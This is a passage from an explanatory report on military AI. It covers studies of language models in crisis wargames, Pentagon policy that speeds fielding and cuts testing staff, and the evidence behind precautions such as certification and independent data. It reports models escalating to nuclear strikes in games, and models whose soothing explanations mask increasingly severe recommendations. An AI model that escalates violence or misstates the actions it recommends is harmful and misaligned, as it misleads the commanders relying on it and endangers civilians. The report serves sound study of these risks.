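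This is a fair objection to any claim that escalation is built in, but the countries still escalated over the 14 days under every remedy. No nuclear strikes occurred with the de-escalation prompt, but it was tested in only ten games, which cannot rule out a true rate of up to about one game in four. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave way on everything would have scored very well.

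Just as 50 words can make a model less likely to escalate, a few careless words may make it more likely to. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched nuclear weapons in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. Few officers would expect such an instruction to affect a decision about nuclear weapons.

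### Models and people in the same game

Researchers can tell whether models escalate more than people only if both play the same game. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The experts advised the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan, first on how to use a new AI weapon and then on what to do after it had killed Chinese sailors by mistake. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, which had no nuclear options.

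The teams could choose among 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Payne cites the study as showing that models were "significantly more aggressive" than people, which is stronger than the study's conclusion that they "can be more aggressive".

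Instructions could also backfire. The president's three priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Including them in the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, perhaps because avoiding escalation came last. The models were also poor stand-ins for people, since describing the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they did.

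These three models are also obsolete, but in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer ones, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave the models the same briefings and options that groups of students had received in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, this fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random choice would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

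Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' explanations still focused on cooperation, stability and reducing risk. A commander who judged the advice by its tone could therefore miss that the recommended actions were becoming more severe. However, the students were not experienced officials, and the comparison covers only 45 second-round decisions.

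### From a game to a war

Models may treat these tasks as fiction. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in a game. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. The models still escalated, but the countries were named after colours, which may have revealed that the scenario was fictional. A staff tool might be more cautious in a real crisis, but it might not refuse a request to "draft five options".

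Limiting models to a fixed list of options also distorts the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all topics, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Letting models answer in their own words is more realistic, but it doesn't make their answers more stable. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models this way, and the answers from each were far more inconsistent than differences in phrasing could explain.

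Human players also escalate in games, where no one is killed, as they did in RAND's wargame. Payne's study and the benchmark had no human players, so neither shows whether people would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules. Lamparth and colleagues cite research that gives some reason to think they would, since early American attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. But those programs worked very differently from language models.

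Finally, a real staff would filter the advice. Most officers would probably notice and reject a recommendation for an unprovoked nuclear strike, but they might miss a show of force ranked slightly too high or a workable concession left out of the draft. Automation bias makes the omission especially hard to catch, because people are bad at noticing options that a machine leaves out.

### What a convincing study would need

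The central question is whether military staffs give worse advice with a language model than without one. To answer it, researchers would have to randomly assign teams of experienced officers to work with or without the model, then compare the options they sent to the commander. The teams would need the system that armed forces actually use, with its own instructions, documents and tools, because it may behave differently from the public model it is built on. The scoring should reward achieving national aims at an acceptable risk, so that neither escalation nor surrender automatically scores best. Researchers should also repeat each request, reword it, and vary the deadline independently of the rest of the scenario.

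Such a study would need many more teams than the 48 that Lamparth and colleagues recruited. If 20% of teams recommended excessive force without the software and 30% did with it, researchers would need about 300 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four or five people per team, that is roughly 2,700 officers in total. Armed forces could collect the data over several years by giving the software to a random half of the teams in staff exercises they already hold.

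## Why do armed forces field systems that are not yet reliable?

Armed forces gave language models to their staffs without waiting for such a study. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its AI office to make the newest commercial models available to military users within 30 days of public release. One explanation for this haste is that rivalry pushes states to skip precautions. Sceptics reply that soldiers have more reason than anyone to avoid a weapon that fails, and that armed forces usually adopt new technology too slowly. Both views fit some of the evidence, but budgets and domestic politics explain several decisions better than either.

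### How competition could lead to cut corners

Competition gives armed forces a reason to field systems early. A force that strikes faster, or fields a new drone a year earlier, may win battles it would otherwise lose. Its rival can't see how well the new system works and fears falling behind. Testing takes time and money, and seems like a waste if it finds nothing wrong. If an untested system fails, much of the harm falls on civilians or allies rather than on the officials who decided when to field it.

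Suppose, using invented figures, that when one state skips tests and its rival doesn't, the first gains 3 points and the rival loses 3. Each state's untested systems also cause accidents that do 4 points of harm, of which that state bears 2. If the rival tests, a state that skips the tests has a net gain of 1. If the rival skips them, a state that also skips them gets no advantage and loses 2, but one that tests loses 3. Both states therefore skip the tests and end up worse off than if both had tested. If each state bore all 4 points of harm from its own systems, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

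Scharre shares this worry but rejects the term "arms race". His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) explains that scholars reserve the term for abnormally fast growth in military spending, more than 10% a year by one definition. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. That estimate is now out of date, since the fiscal 2027 request for Maven and a related platform alone is $2.3 billion. But officials who merely believe they are in a race have the same reason to cut tests short, and Scharre warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety.

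The lead a state gains by fielding a system before it is reliable may be brief. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. But the paper is mainly about civilian regulation, and in a war even a few months' lead could matter a great deal.

### Why commanders might prefer to wait

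Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-recognition experiments with Lauren Kahn and has worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, is among those who stress that commanders have the opposite incentive, to field weapons that work. An unreliable weapon may miss its target or kill the troops using it, and commanders can't plan around a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict. In the example above, this would mean that the state itself bears more than 3 points of the harm, so it would test even without an agreement with its rival.

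*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* argues that American officials overrate new weapons in the short term because of wishful thinking, a "can-do" culture and programme managers who exaggerate to win funding. It uses the railgun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force, as an example. The US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on a railgun and cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out quickly and ships lacked the power to fire it often. The optimism wasted money in this case, but the Navy did not put the unreliable gun on a warship.

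The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, shows that a military will shorten tests even when its own people are on board. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor loses lift. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre quotes the programme manager as saying that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The case is weaker evidence that competition between militaries leads them to field systems early, because the deadline came from the American budget and not from a rival's aircraft.

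Slow adoption does not guarantee careful testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from initial concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Armed forces also tolerate more accidents than most employers. From 2006 to 2020, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths among service members in that period.

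### When waiting is the greater risk

Delay in fielding a system can also kill people, especially when enemy missiles or drones arrive faster than a crew can react. Israel deployed Iron Dome, its defence against short-range rockets, near Beersheba in March 2011, while officials still called it experimental. It shot down its first rocket within two weeks.

Suppose a base expects 50 drone attacks over the next year, and a partly tested gun would stop 30 of them. Another year of tests might improve the gun, but all 50 drones would get through during that year. Commanders have to weigh the 30 attacks the gun would stop against the chance that it fires on a friendly aircraft, which depends on how many fly nearby. A remote outpost with little air traffic might sensibly field the gun at once. Over Iraq in 2003, where Patriot faced nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, the same reasoning favoured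 much more caution. Early fielding is also harder to justify for software that proposes fixed targets, because a strike on a fixed target can usually wait for another check, as the strike on the building in Minab could have.

### What the Pentagon did in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy is the clearest recent support for the competitive argument. The department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026), issued the strategy in a memo on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", apparently meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The memo also uses the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre had urged governments to avoid because it encourages rivals to take shortcuts.

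Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and he set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez's official report of a speech Hegseth gave that month, quotes him as saying the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, not law, so the board could perhaps waive some of them, though the memo doesn't mention the directive. The memo requires monthly reports on how fast projects move and measures of how much people use them, but no measure of how often the systems are wrong.

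The 30-day target leaves little time for realistic trials. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 a day. No staff can hold 100 exercises a day, although a computer can put that many questions to a language model in an hour. However, the memo also calls for operator feedback within days, which is close to what Ding recommends for safety.

Hegseth had already shrunk DOT&E, the testing office that repeatedly reported poor Patriot training. In May 2025 he ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said the office's "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of weapons. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) instead counts authorized civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30.

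A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reported that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. The military branch buying each weapon may still test the other 95 or so, but without this office checking the tests. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO did not show that the cuts had already caused an accident.

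Competition does less to explain the cuts to civilian-harm staff. In early 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut these staff by 65%, keep only a small office in Washington or end the civilian-protection programme. Officials quoted in Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, said he expected the commanders to agree that the programme was "woke" and distracted from "maximum lethality". Nine chose the 65% cut, the option that preserved the most, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would make its operations less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification".

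Hegseth cut the programme much further than the commanders wanted, from nearly 200 people to about two dozen, or almost 90%. Central Command had said it needed at least nine people and was left with one. ProPublica puts Central Command's earlier team at 16, but The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) gives the more common figure of ten, which may leave out unfilled posts. According to a letter released by Senator Luján's office (2026), the department also removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets.

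The programme had problems before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that slow hiring and weak central oversight had delayed it, and that it had not fully met any of its 11 objectives by the end of fiscal 2025. After the proposals to shrink the programme, the Army stopped funding instructors for its "red team" course, which taught officers to challenge assumptions, such as those about a target's identity. Officials told the inspector general that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions and puts the mission at risk.

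These commanders' behaviour fits Horowitz's argument, because they saw the staff as a way to hit the right targets. But a civilian with political reasons to cut the programme had the final say. The cuts freed little money for new weapons, since the whole effort cost an estimated $80 million a year. In April 2026, after the Minab strike, the under secretary for policy proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him.

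The remaining staff at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre developed an AI assistant. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%, The Intercept reported. The time saved could partly make up for the lost staff, but the figure doesn't measure whether the assessments were right.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027, a year and a day after Hegseth announced it. Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo, dated 30 November, says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the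 command as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology.

Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does. This weakens the incentive to buy reliable weapons. If a $10,000 drone fails 30% of the time, each working drone costs about $14,300. If better testing raises the price to $15,000 and cuts failures to 5%, each working drone costs about $15,800. An army that considers only cost would buy the less reliable model, which is reasonable if failed drones crash harmlessly but not if they hit friendly vehicles. However, the memo also set a deadline for the services to establish careers in robotics, which could improve safety. These careers might keep operators in their jobs long enough to become proficient, as Patriot crews often did not.

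Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. Its AI strategy calls for models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military uses and requires "any lawful use" language in contracts, so that the law, rather than a company, limits what the military may do. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October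 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

### Evidence from other armed forces

Ukraine has strong reasons both to field weapons quickly and to reject those that fail. Its forces take new drones into combat within weeks because people die during delays. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine stopped using Anduril's unreliable Altius drones in 2024. This supports Horowitz's view, since the people harmed by the failures could quickly stop using the weapon.

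Russia sent its Uran-9, an armed ground robot, to Syria for trials in 2018. A Russian military researcher later reported that operators had lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Russia seems to have used the war as a test range, since it was not racing anyone there. Trials in a war reveal faults that a normal range would miss, but they also endanger local civilians, because operators cannot always control the armed machine.

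Israel's tolerance for errors depends partly on whom they harm. When Iron Dome misses a rocket, the rocket may hit an Israeli town, so the army learns of the failure at once and has every reason to correct it. Lavender's errors in marking people as militants harmed people in Gaza, and the army accepted an error rate of about 10%, according to its officers' disputed account.

China's armed forces publish very little about accidents, so the evidence comes mostly from what Chinese experts write. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a Georgetown University review of dozens of Chinese-language articles, found that defence experts worried AI was not yet trustworthy enough for combat. In 2021, an American commission on AI had predicted that China and Russia would probably test their systems less rigorously than the United States. American officials who believe this may feel more pressure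 to field systems quickly, even if Chinese officers are as worried about unreliable weapons as they are.

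## Which precautions have evidence behind them?

Even a force in a hurry to field new systems must decide which precautions to pay for. No armed force seems to have published a controlled test of a precaution in combat, so the evidence comes mostly from accident records, comparisons between organizations and reconstructions of single incidents. On that evidence, the main measures rank roughly as follows, from best supported to least:

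| Precaution | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict certification | Faulty equipment in service | Delay, equipment out of use | Decades of accident records, for submarines |
| Independent data sources | One wrong input that misleads every check | Sensors, data links, time | Several well-documented incidents |
| Limits on area, time and target type | Repeated harm from one fault | Missed targets | Sound reasoning, few measurements |
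| Doctrine that favours human judgment | Uncritical trust in a machine | More staff, slower reactions | One comparison, with counterexamples |
| Incident reporting | The same error happening again | Embarrassment, loss of secrecy | A few good cases |
| Software that rechecks targets | Old or contradictory records | False alarms, new complacency | No published results |
| International agreements | Rivals cutting corners, escalation | Freedom of action | No record yet |

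### Certification: the case of SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the US nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive off Massachusetts with 129 men aboard. Two months later, the navy set up SUBSAFE, according to NAVSEA, the command that engineers its ships. The programme covers only the systems exposed to seawater or needed to recover from flooding.

A submarine may not dive without SUBSAFE certification. According to Thresher Base, a submarine veterans' group, the navy must have "objective quality evidence" for every covered part, such as test results and records going back to the metal's original composition, and it keeps these records for the life of the boat. The requirements are not negotiable, and independent reviewers audit the work. Staff retrain every year and study past failures, including the loss of *Thresher*. Anyone who later reopens a certified system has to document and test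 the new work.

These rules address faults that workers could have found but didn't look for. *Thresher* had an overhaul shortly before it sank. The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013) mentions that a new ultrasonic method for inspecting pipe welds was available by then. The shipyard tested only some of the joints before the submarine went back to sea.

As of April 2013, the navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. It lost four submarines outside combat between 1946 and 1968, the last of which, *Scorpion*, did not have full certification. If losses had continued at that rate, the chance of getting through the next 45 years without one would have been less than 1 in 2,000. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the record, though better navigation and training may have contributed. SUBSAFE does not cover every hazard. In 2012 a shipyard worker set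 fire to the submarine *Miami*, and the navy scrapped it.

But submarines are an easy case for this kind of control. The pressure at a given depth never changes, and it does not adapt to exploit weak welds as an enemy might. A pipe changes little in the month after an inspection, while developers may retrain a neural network several times in that period. SUBSAFE's rules would require new evidence for each version, and that evidence would be harder to get, because ultrasound can show a crack in a pipe but no inspection of a network's parameters can show that it will recognize a tank.

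Attempts to copy the programme have not settled whether it works elsewhere. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report*, dated 20 December 2002, compared the agency's safety checks with the navy's and included a plan for a NASA team to observe a SUBSAFE audit. Six weeks later the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up, killing its crew of seven. NASA had studied the navy's model but not yet adopted it, so the accident is not evidence against the model.

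SUBSAFE's methods may suit target records better than AI models, because buildings change slowly and an analyst can check them. A similar rule would allow a building on a strike list only if its record included recent, dated evidence of its current use. If an annual check took an hour per building, which is again a guess, about 11 full-time analysts could cover 20,000 buildings. If one military building in 200 passes into civilian use each year, as in the earlier example, annual checks that caught every change would leave two or three entries in 1,000 wrong at a typical moment, compared with 34 after seven years without checks.

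### Independent data and built-in limits

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended when officers checked sensors that the faults had not affected. At Minab, every reviewer apparently relied on the same label. These cases became famous because of how they ended, so they can't show how often a second source helps. But in systems as different as missile warning and target lists, a source unaffected by an error can reveal it.

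The effort needed to add a second source varies widely. Giving the Patriot battery the Mode 1 codes in 2003 would have taken almost no effort, while a network that shares radar tracks across a whole force takes years to build. The second source must also remain separate until it reaches the person who decides. A single "hostile" symbol that merges a radar track with an IFF reply would prevent that person from checking one against the other, as would a merged summary in nuclear warning.

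Limits on area, time and target type work even when nobody notices a fault in the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a circling munition searches 50 square kilometres an hour in a region with one civilian radar per 100 square kilometres, and mistakes one in ten civilian radars for military ones. In two hours it has about a 10% chance of attacking a civilian radar. If its programmers limit it to half an hour, the chance falls to 2.5%.

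The shorter search also finds only a quarter as many real targets, if those are spread evenly. But if planners know roughly where the enemy radar is, they can confine the weapon to that area with little loss of effectiveness. Such limits reduce effectiveness much more when the weapon's purpose is to search. Limits on target type involve a similar trade-off. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado, but they could have missed a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

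Holding fire by default until a person approves protects against hasty shots and confusion about which mode the system is in. The army added such a control, Weapon Safe, to Patriot after 2003. Whether this default saves lives depends on what the unknown object might be. If a missile that gets through would kill 30 people on average and shooting down a friendly jet would kill two, then firing minimizes expected deaths once the chance of a missile exceeds about 6% (2 ÷ 32). If the object might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is about 91% (290 ÷ 320). The default should therefore differ between a ship near a civilian air route and an outpost under rocket fire.

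Airliners offer some evidence about how firm such limits should be. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare the two main manufacturers. Airbus builds in hard limits that stop pilots from flying outside the aircraft's safe range, while Boeing's aircraft warn pilots but let them override the limits. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, so neither approach is clearly better.

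Boeing added software to the 737 Max that could act on the controls, but did not explain the change properly. Two crashes followed, killing 346 people. The brief suggests that the change broke Boeing's own principle of designing for what pilots already knew. The improvised standby rule for Patriot launchers in 2003 had a similar weakness, since it changed what a familiar order would do.

Alerts are easier to add than limits but also easier to ignore. According to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike, and the word "Verify" on a screen did not help Skitka's students. The CSET brief describes a similar case at Tesla, which recalled two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were not paying enough attention while the software steered. Tesla sent them an update with more prominent alerts and further checks. Four months later, American regulators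 opened an investigation into whether the update worked.

Tesla's update also included a stronger measure, suspending the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. A targeting system could similarly show the age of every record and remove a building from the strike list when its record became too old. This would be most disruptive in a situation like the one before Minab, on the first day of a war, when many records would need checking at once and commanders would want an override.

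### Patriot and Aegis: similar machines, different organizations

The same CSET brief uses Patriot and Aegis to examine how much an organization can influence its operators' trust. Both offer a similar range of modes, from manual identification to automatic firing. But Aegis crews can separately switch on rules for querying IFF, labelling tracks and removing false tracks from the display, while Patriot has a single mode for automatic identification.

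The larger differences were in how the two services used the machines. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training consisted largely of drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 navy training manual said IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the army had organized itself to favour the machine's decisions and the navy to favour human ones.

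This is plausible, but the brief compares only two organizations with different tasks. A Patriot battery facing a ballistic missile may not have time for several people to discuss a track. The brief also does not compare how many correct and mistaken engagements each system had, so it cannot show that the navy's approach causes fewer errors. That approach also requires larger crews and longer training, and it slows reactions.

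The paper treats *Vincennes* as evidence that a human-centred doctrine can fail under stress. On 22 December 2024, the month after it was published, *Gettysburg* provided a second example by firing at two American jets, despite having a large command team and a captain who made the decision himself. A doctrine of relying on people is of little use when, as on *Gettysburg*, nobody has told them that their IFF is failing.

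The 1991 manual also shows that distrusting a machine does not necessarily make a crew more careful about firing. The manual advised crews who got no IFF reply to send aircraft to investigate, but if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following this rule could distrust its IFF and still shoot down a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Crews in 2024 may have had different instructions, but the example suggests that commanders should examine what doctrine requires people to do when they are unsure.

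### Checking AI with more AI

After the Minab strike, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relayed Bloomberg reporting in September 2026, describes the main ones. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

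These changes address the right failure, but their effect depends on whether the second check uses different data from the first. If the software checks the same official record, and that record labels a building as part of a naval base, it will probably repeat the label. Business listings, school websites and recent satellite pictures are a separate source, and for the school in Minab they would have contradicted the record. The published accounts do not show how often the new check has such material. Information about military sites in closed countries may be scarce, and an enemy could plant false listings to protect a headquarters.

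Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the building from one strike list, the wrong label may remain in the database, where another command could use it. The wrong label at Minab stayed in place in much the same way after an analyst's note in 2019. The remedy is to require somebody to correct the original entry, which takes staff time.

False alarms are another drawback. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and the software flags eight of them along with 5% of the correct ones. Analysts would receive about 58 flags, about 50 of them false. They could investigate all 58 in a day or two, but after a few weeks of mostly false alarms they might start to dismiss the flags.

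The software could also make people less careful about targets it does not flag. Suppose reviewers working alone would catch five of the ten errors. If they stop looking and rely entirely on the software, the result is better if it catches eight but worse if it catches only four. Bloomberg reported that before Minab, some staff already expected Maven to flag old data, so this kind of reliance is likely. The Pentagon would need to measure the software's catch rate by hiding known errors in its test lists.

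No published results yet show that the changes work. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars about an earlier period, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that using AI in American targeting in Somalia had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the technology arrived, but the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could explain the increase without AI.

### Learning from accidents

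The *Thresher* inquiry shows how an armed force can learn from an accident. It produced 166 findings of fact and 19 recommendations, which the navy evaluated and built into SUBSAFE's requirements, according to congressional testimony reprinted by SpaceRef. The navy never established the exact cause of the sinking, but it corrected the deficiencies that investigators had found. The Pentagon could treat Minab the same way, because the old record, the optional vetting and the bypassed warnings all need attention whether or not AI contributed.

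The navy acted in 1963 despite the secrecy, which kept outsiders from checking the official account for decades. A lawsuit in 2019 forced the navy to release its files, and from September 2020 it published more than 4,000 pages, including 1,700 pages of testimony. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, volunteer researchers who studied the files concluded that SUBSAFE could have prevented the loss. Their judgement supports the programme, although people who know how an accident happened can easily overrate the rules written in response to it.

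Central Command's changes to Maven similarly came before any public report on Minab. An organization can therefore learn in private, at least about its own faults, but other commands, allies and the makers of similar software learn much less. In 2003, news that Patriot was showing false missiles did not get from Jordan to Kuwait, even within one army.

Armed forces also need reports of faults that have not yet killed anyone, such as the IFF problems aboard *Gettysburg* before the shootdown. In American civil aviation, pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA and generally escape penalties for unintentional violations. Such a system needs little more than staff to read the reports and managers willing to forgo some punishments. A military version could be classified, but the services would still need to share reports with each other and with the contractors who can correct the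 faults.

Confidential reporting is not enough after a strike that seriously harms civilians. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after such a strike. A pause would allow time to check the database before any errors in it lead to more wrong strikes. It could also give the enemy time to recover, so a rule might suspend only the strikes that depend on the same kind of record. Without a rule, publication can take a long time. The Pentagon took more than a year to accept that its February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria had killed a civilian, in a review that Airwars describes as "quietly released".

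Public databases are meant to fill the gap but have to rely on news reports. One example comes from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) attributes significant civilian casualties, including those at the school, to attacks that used Maven's recommendations. Officials and journalists still dispute that link, but the AI-generated summary presents it as settled. Researchers can use such a database to find incidents, but counting its entries would not give a reliable error rate.

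### What states have promised each other

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses the danger that software could start a nuclear war without an order. It was a political statement, not a treaty, so it isn't legally binding and provides no inspections. It also does not restrict AI in the warning systems that would inform the decision. Neither government gave up much, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide. The statement could still make it more embarrassing for a later leader to hand that decision to a machine.

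The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. It calls for legal reviews, trained operators, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The declaration has less legal force than the directive, because the Pentagon can discipline an officer who ignores its policy, while a state that ignores the declaration faces only criticism. The declaration may help smaller armed forces that have no policy of their own, but its supporters have no accident figures to show that it has made anyone safer.

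Governments agreed at a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had urged governments to move to binding rules. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

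The decision commits governments to a process but does not yet require them to change, test or withdraw any weapon. The talks work by consensus, so one state can block a strong text. A treaty could still turn some of the design limits into law, for example by restricting where an autonomous weapon may operate and for how long. States would have to agree on how to verify limits that exist mainly in software, which an owner could change after inspectors leave. Because the talks concern weapons, new rules might not cover programs that only propose targets for people to approve.
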